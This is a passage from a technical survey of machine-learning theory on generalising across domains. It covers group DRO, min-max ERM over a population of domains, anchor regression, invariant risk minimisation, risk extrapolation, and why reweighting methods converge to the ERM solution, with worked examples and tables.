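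Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao trained neural networks on fixed datasets, imitating on-demand sampling by drawing batches more often from groups with high loss. The group DRO method of Sagawa and colleagues instead draws all groups equally often and multiplies their losses by weights. With standard regularisation, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.4% for the resampling method, 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for ERM. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it was 88.9%, 41.7% and 41.1%. Strong weight decay raised group DRO to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, but hardly changed the resampling method's accuracy on CelebA. The need for strong regularisation may therefore come partly from group DRO's way of pursuing the worst-group objective. However, with early stopping on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the resampling method reached only 43.1%, against 77.7% for group DRO.

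### Domains drawn from a population

None of these guarantees cover a hospital that supplied no data. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that the training domains and the new ones are independent draws from one population of domains, just as statisticians often assume that examples are independent draws from one distribution. The goal is to learn a classifier with an error of at most τ in nearly all domains in the population, assuming that some classifier in the class achieves a slightly lower error in every one.

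The number of domains it needs depends on the classifiers' domain shattering dimension. The classifiers shatter a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some classifier has an error below τ − α in every domain of the first part and above τ in every domain of the second. (This margin α is unrelated to the limit on negative weights.) The dimension s is the size of the largest set they can shatter. It is the VC dimension with domains in place of points, and low and high error in place of the two labels.

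A class with two classifiers, which Dwork and colleagues use to show that pooled ERM can fail, is small enough to work through:

| Classifier | Error in half of the domains | Error in the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Uneven | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Let τ = 0.35 and α = 0.04, so that an error below 0.31 counts as good and one above 0.35 as bad. In a domain from the second half, the steady classifier is good and the uneven one is bad, so the class shatters that domain. Shattering two domains would take four classifiers, one for each combination of good and bad, so the dimension is 1.

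Pooled ERM chooses the uneven classifier unless at least 60% of the training domains come from the second half. With plenty of data in each domain, it makes this choice about 62% of the time with ten domains and about 97% of the time with 100. More domains make the mistake more likely because they bring the averages closer to 0.25 and 0.3. The uneven classifier fails in half of all new domains.

Dwork and colleagues replace the average with a maximum. Their min-max ERM picks the classifier whose highest training error over the domains is lowest. In the example, it goes wrong only if every training domain comes from the first half, which for ten domains happens once in 1,024 times. In general, with n training domains and enough data in each, the share of new domains where its error exceeds τ is at most of order

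(s log²n + log(1/δ))/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The data requirement is about d/ε² examples per domain, so this learner samples every domain fully.

They also prove a lower bound of order (s + log(1/δ))/n for any learner, which matches the upper bound up to a factor of log²n. The lower bound holds for an error threshold somewhat stricter than τ, and it may require adding a few domains to the population. Some such addition is unavoidable because, if no two domains share any inputs, the best classifier for each might be known in advance, and the learner would then need no training domains even if s were large.

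The dimension s is at most of order d log(1/α), so any class that can learn one domain from finite data can also learn a population of domains. However, s can exceed d. For example, classifiers that label every whole number from some cut-off upwards as 1 have VC dimension 1, since they can't label two points in every possible way, but they can shatter four domains when α = 0.01, by a construction of Dwork and colleagues. If all the domains are similar enough, s is at most 1 however flexible the class is.

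These numbers are discouraging for benchmarks with few domains. Camelyon17, for example, has three training hospitals, so even with s = 1, δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant set to one, the upper bound on the share of failures is above 100%.

### Bounds from 2026

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, also draw domains from a population, but they bound the average error over new domains. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the models can match random plus and minus signs on the data. Part of their bound is of order

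√((C − 1) log(1/δ)/(kK)),

for k training domains. C limits how far any domain may depart from the average domain, and is an average squared density ratio like the V² of Ma and colleagues. K is a lower limit on the curvature of the space of internal representations, which must be positive, as on a sphere. More examples from the same domains do not reduce this term. The theory also assumes covariate shift, so it excludes domains that label the same input differently.

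In the experiments, training networks with ERM on more source domains usually narrowed the gap between training and test error, but this gap can also narrow because training error rises. In any case, an average guarantee is too weak for the present question, because the uneven classifier above is the right choice by that standard.

Two other papers make claims that would matter here if their proofs were sound. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, concludes that pooled ERM needs fewer examples per domain as the number of domains grows, down to a fixed floor. The proof assumes that the pooled model fits the training data at least as well as separate models for each domain would. This assumption fails when two domains give opposite labels to the same inputs. The pooled model is then wrong half the time on average, while the separate models are always right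 and the stated bound tends to zero. When one classifier is perfect in every domain, the average error depends on the total number of examples, so the number needed per domain has no fixed floor.

The other paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), concerns explicit regularisation directly. It concludes that with little data, a sufficiently strong penalty on the model's size guarantees a small gap between training and test error, apart from a term for the distance between source and target that no penalty removes. The central inequality is false. With ten domains of 100 examples each, and every loss set to 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin, the average loss exceeds its expected value by 0.016 or more about 16% of the time, but the inequality puts the probability below 10⁻²¹. The paper also applies this inequality, which is stated for a model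 fixed in advance, to a model chosen using the data. It therefore does not prove its case for strong penalties.

### Random domains and chosen ones

In multi-distribution learning, the adversary is part of the algorithm and can only reweight domains that the learner can sample from. The resulting guarantee still covers a real adversary who picks any mixture of those k domains, because a model's risk on a mixture is never higher than its risk on the worst of the domains. If the model is random, the adversary must choose the mixture before the model is drawn, as in the games with perturbed leaders. The guarantee does not cover new kinds of domain or combinations with negative weights.

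For a population of domains, the guarantee allows failure in a small share γ of them, and an adversary free to choose the test domain would pick one of those. A weaker adversary might only be able to make some kinds of hospital up to B times as common as they were in the population that supplied the training domains. The share of failures can then rise to Bγ, so the learner needs roughly B times as many training domains for the same protection. This is the bounded likelihood ratio from covariate shift, applied to domains instead of inputs, so each additional observation is another hospital.

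## Causal theory of extrapolation

The game with negative weights covers more than mixtures of the training domains, but it includes combinations that no dataset could produce. A causal model instead treats a new domain as the result of an intervention. The model gives a rule for how each variable arises from its causes, and an intervention replaces some of these rules and leaves the rest unchanged. For instance, a new hospital scanner changes the rule for how tissue appears in an image, but not the rule for how disease affects tissue.

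If the adversary can intervene in any way on variables other than the label Y, the model with the lowest worst-case risk predicts Y only from its direct causes. This model can be too conservative when real interventions are mild. Adding a penalty to ERM can produce a compromise between this model and the ERM solution.

### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) studies linear models with an "anchor" A, a variable that influences the others in the model but is not influenced by them. The anchor might be a time period or a hospital label. The learner observes it in training but does not need it at test time.

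For a model that predicts bX, the error Y − bX has a part that a linear function of A could predict and a remainder that it couldn't. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part predictable from A)²].

With γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ERM. A larger γ adds a penalty on the part of the error that can be predicted from the anchor A. If A is a hospital label, this part is the average error in each hospital, so the penalty falls on models that predict too high in one hospital and too low in another.

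Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for every b, this objective equals the highest risk over a set of shifts. Each shift replaces the influence of A with a push v that doesn't depend on the noise. The push must go in a direction in which A moved the training data, and its squared size may be at most γ times the average squared size of A's influence in that direction. The proof is short because the model is linear. The error is a noise term, which the push leaves unchanged, plus a term proportional to the push. The noise averages to zero, so the risk is the average square of the first term plus the square of the second, and the largest permitted push multiplies A's contribution to the risk by γ.

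In a small example, A and H are independent standard normal variables, the learner never sees H, and

X = A + H, Y = X + 2H.

The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but X also carries information about H, which raises Y further. The error of the model bX is (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H. In a new domain where A always equals v, the risk is therefore (3 − b)² + v²(1 − b)², and its maximum over v² ≤ γ is

(3 − b)² + γ(1 − b)².

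This is the anchor regression objective, and its minimum is at b = (3 + γ)/(1 + γ).

| Model | Risk at v = 0 | Worst risk, v² ≤ 1 | Worst risk, v² ≤ 9 | Worst risk, v² ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (γ = 1), b = 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 101 |
| Anchor regression with γ = 9, b = 1.2 | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.6 | 7.24 |
| Causal effect (γ → ∞), b = 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

ERM is minimax-optimal for worst-case risk when shifts are no stronger than the variation of A in training. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) notes that least squares gets this guarantee automatically from the theorem. For stronger shifts, ERM's worst-case risk, 1 + γ, grows without limit, while the lowest attainable worst-case risk, 4γ/(1 + γ), stays below 4. The ratio between them is therefore unbounded, and more data does not reduce it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe ERM's problem as a kind of overfitting that "may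 even affect the population version".

The learner still has to choose γ. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), one can set it to the factor by which future shifts might exceed the observed variation. One can also hold out each domain in turn and choose the γ whose worst error on the held-out domains is lowest. This second method prepares the model only for shifts about as large as the differences among the training domains.

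### Why weight decay is a different penalty

In the example, weight decay could also have reduced b from 2 to 1.2, but only because ERM's coefficient was too large. If Y = X − 2H instead, ERM gives b = 0 and anchor regression with γ = 9 gives b = 0.8. Their worst-case risks over v² ≤ 9 are again 10 and 3.6. Weight decay shrinks coefficients towards zero, so it leaves b at 0 however strong it is.

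Weight decay is minimax-optimal for another set of shifts. Suppose that at test time every input contains a new measurement error, independent of everything else, with variance up to γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the worst-case risk is then the training risk plus γ‖b‖². The added term is the ordinary weight decay penalty, which protects against noisier measurements but not against a change in A.

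A preference for small weights can do harm. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem with more inputs than examples, where predicting the label from its cause takes weights of about a million and predicting it from one of its effects takes weights of about a millionth. Among the models that fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest weights uses the effect, whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain.

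### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues want a model to keep only the relations that hold in every domain. In their first example, the input X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect of it:

- X₁ has variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1.

The variance σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Since X₂ follows Y closely, ERM on equal amounts of data from both domains puts a weight of about 0.94 on X₂ and 0.06 on X₁. If an intervention then fixes X₂ at 1,000, ERM's risk rises from about 1 to about 879,000. Minimising the larger of the two training risks gives a similar model, because it amounts to ERM on a different mixture of the two domains.

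The one observable difference between X₁ and X₂ is that, when each is used alone, the best coefficient for X₁ is 1 in both domains, whereas the best coefficient for X₂ depends on σ². Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for a representation of the inputs on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain. Of such pairs of representation and classifier, it picks the one with the lowest total risk.

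This search contains a separate optimisation for every domain, which makes it hard to carry out. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

R₁(Φ) + … + Rₘ(Φ) + λ · (s₁² + … + sₘ²),

where Φ is now the whole predictor and sᵢ is the slope of Rᵢ(w · Φ) with respect to the number w at w = 1. If the slope is zero in a domain, scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not improve them there. In the example, only two linear predictors have zero slope in both domains. One is X₁ and the other predicts zero for every case, and X₁ has the lower risk.

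On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues raised test accuracy from 17.1% with ERM to 66.9% with invariant risk minimisation, although they used test results to choose the settings. Their theorem for the linear case requires the noise in Y to be independent of the features whose relation to Y is stable. The anchor regression example violates this condition because H is part of both X and the noise in Y.

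### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the source of the bounded affine combinations, also contains a simpler penalty, V-REx, that pursues the same two aims of lowering the training risks and making them more alike. It minimises

R₁ + … + Rₘ + c · variance(R₁, …, Rₘ).

With c = 0, this is ERM on equally weighted domains. As c grows, the model must have the same risk in every training domain.

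A learner can identify the causes of Y by finding a model whose risk is equal across domains. If a linear model gives an input the wrong weight and an experimenter fixes that input at a value x, the model's error contains a term proportional to x, so its risk is a quadratic function of x. Such a function can take the same value at two points but not at three. Requiring equal risk across three different settings of each input therefore rules out every model except the causal one. This proof assumes that the learner observes all the direct causes of Y, that domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that Y is equally noisy everywhere. With 20 inputs, it requires 60 interventions.

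The anchor regression example shows how these methods differ. Suppose half the training data comes from a domain where A has variance 0.5 and half from one where A has variance 1.5. Pooled ERM still gives b = 2. The other rows follow from the same risk formula.

| Method, choosing among models bX | b | Worst risk, v² ≤ 9 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2 | 10 |
| Lowest maximum risk over the training domains | 1.8 | 7.2 |
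| Risk extrapolation with weights down to −7.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Exactly equal risks (V-REx, c → ∞) | 1 | 4 |
| IRM | 0 | 18 |

Risk extrapolation with α = 7.5 has the same objective as anchor regression with γ = 9, because 8.5 times the risk in the second domain minus 7.5 times the risk in the first equals (3 − b)² + 9(1 − b)². In this case, the weighted sum is the risk in a possible domain, even though one weight is negative. Risk extrapolation also works without observing A, as long as the strength of A differs between the domains.

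Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does worse than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in this example. The best coefficient b for the model bX is 2.33 in one domain and 1.8 in the other, so no single b is optimal in both, and only b = 0 satisfies IRM's constraint.

The ranking reverses in the example with a cause and an effect. The correct model, X₁, has a risk of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other because the noise in Y differs. The only linear predictor with equal risks is X₂, whose risk is 1 in both. A strong V-REx penalty therefore selects the input that IRM discards. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their method did poorly in simulations where the noise varied between domains.

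The second row of the table is maximum risk minimisation, which Freni and colleagues apply to random forests (averages of many decision trees). They assume no causal structure, and their guarantee covers mixtures of the training domains. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the noise is constant, it also covers domains whose regression function is a mixture of the training ones. In a simulation with three domains, the squared distance from the best possible minimax model for mixtures was 2.25 for their forests, 6.97 for an ordinary random forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with group DRO. The theory gives no guarantee for stronger shifts.

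### When there are too few domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many domains IRM needs in a simple classification problem. The label y is 1 or −1. The invariant and environmental features are both normally distributed around means that depend on y, but only the environmental means change between domains. The learner observes linear combinations of all the features and has unlimited data from every domain.

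If there are more domains than environmental features, then, apart from degenerate cases, every useful solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. The best such solution is also minimax-optimal over all possible domains. If there are no more domains than environmental features, and the domains' means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training risk than the correct one.

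IRM can rely on a combination of environmental features that is invariant only across the training domains. Suppose there are two training domains and two environmental features, with means (2y, y) in one domain and (y, 2y) in the other, and independent noise of variance 1. The sum of the features has mean 3y in both domains, so IRM treats it as invariant. If the only truly invariant feature has mean y and variance 1, a classifier that uses it alone is wrong 16% of the time. IRM combines it with the sum and is wrong about 1% of the time in the training domains, but about 93% of the time in a new domain with means (−2y, −y).

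ERM finds the same classifier in this example because the two domains mirror each other. Penalising the variance of the risks changes nothing, since the risks are already equal. A third training domain with means (2y, 2y) would solve the problem for IRM, because no combination of the two features would then look the same in all three domains. Photographs, however, may have thousands of environmental features.

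In the non-linear case, counting domains no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough there, almost all of these predictions are wrong.

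This theorem shows that such a predictor exists and nearly minimises the objective, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare the result to their work on regret, where they also found that no method improves on ERM. The comparison does not extend to linear problems with enough domains, where the invariant predictor has a lower worst-case risk than ERM.

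### When the penalty measures the wrong thing

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding domains may not fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs. One represents the digit's shape and differs from the label 10% of the time in every domain. The other represents its colour and differs from the label 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The loss is half the squared error.

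| Predictor | Loss in the two training domains | Loss in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version, which IRMv1 approximates, relies on colour even more than ERM does because it requires only that multiplying the predictions by a constant would not improve them. Full IRM requires that no change of any kind would improve them, so each prediction must mean the same thing in every domain. In this problem, two domains are enough to identify every predictor that passes either test, but too many pass the linear one. Adding training domains does not change which predictor the linear version selects, provided that colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each domain.

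Full IRM can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by domain. If θ is negative in every training domain, IRM selects the second predictor, although its loss is higher than the first's wherever θ is positive.

Sampling error can also make the method fail. To imitate finite data from three training domains, Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point. No useful predictor then satisfied the linear constraint exactly, and the method returned zero for every input. A moderate penalty λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose λ.

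*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) analyses a different problem, which arises with large networks. If a function is never negative and its slope changes by at most L per unit, its squared slope is at most 2L times its value. So if a predictor's total training risk is δ, the squared slope of its risk is at most 2Lδ in every training domain, whichever features it uses. A network that fits its training data exactly therefore has no IRMv1 penalty, even if it relies entirely on backgrounds.

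Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring the slope for each example before averaging, then extrapolating the resulting penalty across domains with negative weights or a variance term. In their experiments, this method outperformed earlier variants of IRM. The problem remains when the model fits the data exactly, because the slope is then zero for every example. With noisy labels, the penalty is also positive for the correct invariant predictor, so it partly penalises noise.

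### How many examples the penalty costs

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the sample sizes that ERM and IRM need when the learner chooses from a finite set of predictors. Under covariate shift, the relation between label and input is the same in every environment, so an invariance penalty has nothing to remove and both methods have the same target predictor. Their sample requirements are similar, and IRM's bound is never smaller than ERM's.

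When some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, ERM converges to the wrong predictor. For linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within a distance of order √ε of the right one after on the order of 1/ε² examples, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many examples. The number of domains in the theorem is of order nᵖ for n inputs and polynomials of degree p, or about 10,000 for 100 inputs and quadratic relations.

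Ahuja and colleagues also prove that the invariant predictor is minimax-optimal for squared loss under two assumptions. The first is that the expected label, given the invariant features, is the same in all domains, with the same constant noise. The second is that the set of possible domains includes one where the remaining inputs add no information about the label. If the adversary can't remove that information completely, a model that uses some of it may have a lower worst-case risk, as b = 1.2 did in the anchor regression example.

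### Beyond the range of the training inputs

Because every relation in it was linear, anchor regression could guard against a push of 3 after training on data with an average squared push of 1. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, ask what remains possible when the relations may be non-linear and hidden variables may affect both inputs and label. They prove that strong assumptions about the function from input to label are necessary whenever interventions push the inputs outside their training range.

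Suppose that the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the label always equals the input there. At an input of 2, the true function might give 2 or 12. No amount of training data can distinguish these cases, and any prediction is off by at least 5 in one of them. Neither a penalty, nor more domains within the same range, nor knowing that the input causes the label would help.

Christiansen and colleagues therefore assume that the function continues in a straight line outside the training range. Their method, NILE, uses an observed external variable that influences the inputs, much like an anchor, to estimate the causal function within the range, and then extends it linearly. They prove that the estimate converges to a minimax solution under their assumptions, but outside the range this guarantee depends on the function actually being linear there.

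Kamath and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how domains vary. If the probabilities of inputs and labels are only required to vary continuously with a domain parameter, an invariance can hold in infinitely many training domains and fail in a new one. With finitely many inputs and labels, two domains are almost always enough for full IRM if the dependence is analytic, meaning that its behaviour on any small interval determines it everywhere.

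### Which shifts favour the penalty

The penalty's advantage depends on the assumption that test domains differ from training domains in the same directions as the training domains differ from one another, only more strongly. The advantage can be lost when a strong shift occurs in a different direction. In the anchor regression example, suppose that A stays at zero and the hidden variable H moves by 3 instead. The risk is then 10(3 − b)², which is 10 for ERM, 32.4 for anchor regression with γ = 9 and 40 for the causal effect. The same penalty reduced the worst risk from 10 to 3.6 when A shifted. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal effect does worse than ERM for shifts in H of every size.

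A learner could protect against shifts in H by using an anchor that influences H, but only if the training data contain one. Domain labels are therefore useful to the extent that the training domains already vary in whatever will change later. The functional form must also be right, since it determines how a stronger shift affects the risk. When both conditions hold, explicit regularisation can reduce worst-case risk relative to ERM by an arbitrarily large factor, even with infinite data. But this regularisation acts on differences between domains, so its success is not evidence for the strong weight decay and early stopping that Sagawa and colleagues used.

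## Why robust reweighting often returns the ERM model

Strong weight decay and early stopping have a separate rationale, based on how DRO trains a classifier. DRO uses the same training examples as ERM and changes only their weights. If the weights do not affect the final classifier, DRO returns the ERM model. This can happen for two unrelated reasons. One is that the adversary has too much freedom, and the remedy is to restrict it. The other is that the model fits every training example exactly, and in this case regularisation does matter.

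### An adversary who can reweight every example

The f-divergence balls that Duchi and Namkoong studied let the adversary give each example its own weight r, as long as the average of f(r) stays within the radius ρ. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu and colleagues ask what this adversary achieves in classification. People judge a classifier by its error rate, the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one). Gradient methods can't minimise this loss because it is flat almost everywhere, so training uses a smooth substitute. A common one is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence in the right label.

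Their Theorem 1 concerns the 0-1 loss. If one classifier has a lower error rate than another on the training distribution, it also has a lower worst-case error rate over the ball, unless the worst case has already reached 100%. The adversary can only gain by moving weight from correctly classified cases to misclassified ones. All errors cost the same, so it has no reason to prefer some errors to others, and the worst case depends only on how many there are. For f(r) = (r − 1)² and an error rate of p, the worst case works out as

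p + √(ρp(1 − p)),

which rises with p until it reaches 1 at p = 1/(1 + ρ).

Suppose two groups each supply half the data and ρ = 0.5. One classifier is wrong 15% of the time in both groups. The other is never wrong in the first group and wrong 25% of the time in the second.

| Classifier's errors in the two groups | Average error | Worst case, every example reweighted | Worst case, only the groups reweighted |
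|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 15% | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| 0% and 25% | 12.5% | 36% | 21% |

When the adversary can reweight every example, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is the same one that ERM returns, even though that classifier errs far more often on one group. Choosing the strength of a penalty on the model's weights by this worst-case error therefore gives the same result as choosing it by the ordinary error rate.

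### DRO as ERM with a steeper loss

Training does not use the 0-1 loss, so Hu and colleagues also analyse smooth losses. They prove (Theorem 3) that any stationary point of the DRO objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples. At the stationary point, the adversary gives larger weights to examples with larger losses, so each weight can be written as a rising function of the loss. Multiplying this function by the slope of the original loss gives the slope of the steeper loss.

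For example, under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with f(r) = r log r, the adversary's weights are proportional to exp(loss/γ), where γ depends on the radius and the losses. If γ = 1, an example with margin m has a weight proportional to 1 + e^(−m). The slope of the logistic loss is −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), so weight times slope is proportional to −e^(−m), the slope of the exponential loss e^(−m). In that case, DRO with the logistic loss has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as ERM with the exponential loss.

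Predicting labels correctly on the training distribution still lowers the exponential loss. With a completely flexible model and unlimited data, minimising either loss gives the classifier that predicts the most common label at each input. Hu and colleagues prove this for DRO in Theorem 2. Suppose the adversary gave the rarer label at some input enough weight to change the prediction. The more common label would then have the larger loss, and the adversary would do better to move weight back to it.

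DRO and ERM can still return different classifiers under these theorems, because a steeper loss can change the result when the model is limited. Duchi and Namkoong's DRO reduced errors on rare typed digits, which is consistent with Theorem 1 because the experiment measured the error on one group instead of the worst case over the whole ball. In regression, training and testing usually use the same loss, so a steeper loss can give real protection.

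A steeper loss also makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The logistic loss is about twice as steep at m = −5 as at m = 0, while the exponential loss is about 148 times as steep, so a single mislabelled example can have a large effect on the model.

*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) demonstrates this sensitivity on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. Two kinds of DRO without group labels had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai then removed 1,000 examples on which ERM models had high losses, and both DRO methods became stable and outperformed ERM. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them unstable again but hardly affected ERM. Removing high-loss examples may also remove difficult but genuine cases, so flipping labels gives better evidence that outliers caused the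 problems.

### Restricting the adversary to groups

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to make the adversary give all examples in a group the same weight. The person training the model chooses the groups, and so states which shifts are plausible. For f(r) = (r − 1)² and a moderate radius, the worst-case risk becomes

average risk + √ρ · (standard deviation of the group risks),

where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. Errors concentrated in one group now cost more than the same number spread evenly, as in the last column of the table.

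They tested this on eight datasets with linear classifiers, treating each class as a group. The next table gives the results for four of them, with a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5. In the worst case, only the class proportions can change.

| Dataset | Average error: ERM, DRO over examples, DRO over groups | Worst-case error: ERM, DRO over examples, DRO over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3%, 15.4%, 18.7% | 30.4%, 30.4%, 19.1% |
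| Letter | 14.3%, 15.2%, 19.3% | 36.6%, 34.7%, 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0%, 11.5%, 12.7% | 14.4%, 15.9%, 13.8% |
| Satimage | 25.2%, 30.8%, 32.2% | 39.5%, 47.9%, 39.6% |

DRO over groups had the lowest worst-case error on all of the eight datasets except Satimage, but its average error was usually higher. DRO over examples had a higher average error than ERM on all eight, though sometimes only slightly.

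Regularisation does not explain these differences, because all three methods used a weight penalty and chose its strength by cross-validation. Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the adversary's freedom and to the mismatch between training and test losses, so their paper is not evidence that DRO needs strong regularisation. The evidence for that need comes from models that fit their training data exactly, where even group weights can lose their effect.

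### Weights that fade during training

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, for instance to make a rare class count more. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first observed the problem when they trained neural networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough training most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

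A weight penalty restored some of the importance weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also helped in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Byrd and Lipton found it perplexing that the influence of importance weights depends on the degree of regularisation, which seems unrelated to the weights.

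Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the observation mathematically, using the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the explanation to weights that change during training. They define generalised reweighting as any method that repeats two steps:

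1. Give each training example i a weight qᵢ, with the weights summing to one.
2. Move the model's parameters a small step downhill on the weighted loss.

ERM gives every example the weight 1/n. Importance weighting by group gives every group the same total weight. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land therefore counts about 21 times as much as under ERM. Group DRO raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, using the same Hedge rule as multi-distribution learning. DRO over an f-divergence ball is also a case of generalised reweighting.

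### Why only one exact fit is within reach

Take a linear model that predicts θ·x, with the squared loss ½(θ·x − y)² and more parameters than training examples. One step with step size η changes θ to

θ − η · [q₁(θ·x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + qₙ(θ·xₙ − yₙ)xₙ].

Whatever the weights are, every step adds some multiple of each training input to θ, so the total change in θ since the start always stays in the span of the inputs.

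Infinitely many values of θ fit the training data exactly, but only one differs from the starting point by a linear combination of the training inputs. Suppose there were two, and let D be their difference. Both give the same predictions on the training data, so D·xᵢ = 0 for every training input. But D is itself a linear combination of those inputs, so D·D = 0, which means D = 0 and the two are the same. So if the training error goes to zero, every reweighting method that starts from the same point as ERM ends at the same model.

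Zhai and colleagues prove that the training error goes to zero if no input is a linear combination of the others, the steps are small enough, and each example's weight converges to a positive value. A DRO method that gives some examples zero weight may not meet the last condition. If it fits the training data exactly anyway, the argument about D still applies.

The weights do affect how quickly the model fits each example. Suppose that two inputs have length one and are at right angles, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and that θ starts at zero. Each step leaves a fraction 1 − ηqᵢ of the remaining error on example i. With η = 0.1, the model has fitted the following fractions of the two labels:

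| Steps | Example with weight 0.9 | Example with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weights still have a large effect after 10 or 100 steps but almost none after 1,000, which is why early stopping can make reweighting work.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the result on six images from MNIST, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, with a linear model of 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss and converged to the same parameters.

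### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but a very wide one can fit its training data while its parameters barely move. Near the starting point θ₀, its output is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters. This approximation is a linear model whose inputs are the slopes, so the argument about the span applies to it. Under similar conditions on the slopes and the weights, Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of a reweighted network and of the same network trained by ERM eventually differ by at most order 1/w^(1/4), where w is the width. They had to repair an earlier proof that such approximations hold throughout training, which they did by starting all the weights in the last layer at zero.

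This starting point makes the result less informative about ordinary deep learning. When the last layer's weights are zero, a small change in an earlier layer has no effect on the output, so the linear approximation adjusts only the last layer and leaves the features as they were at random initialisation. Ordinary networks learn their features, and the example weights might influence which features they learn before the fit becomes exact. The theorem doesn't rule out a lasting difference from this influence, so Byrd and Lipton's experiments are important evidence that the effect of the example weights also fades in standard networks.

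### How strong the penalty must be

Suppose that we add the penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the weighted loss. In the example with two inputs at right angles, the model then fits a fraction

q/(q + μ)

of the label of an example with weight q. The weights now affect the final model, but a weak penalty leaves very little of their effect.

| Penalty μ | Fitted at weight 0.9 | Fitted at weight 0.1 | Average training loss, labels of size 1 |
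|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.065 |

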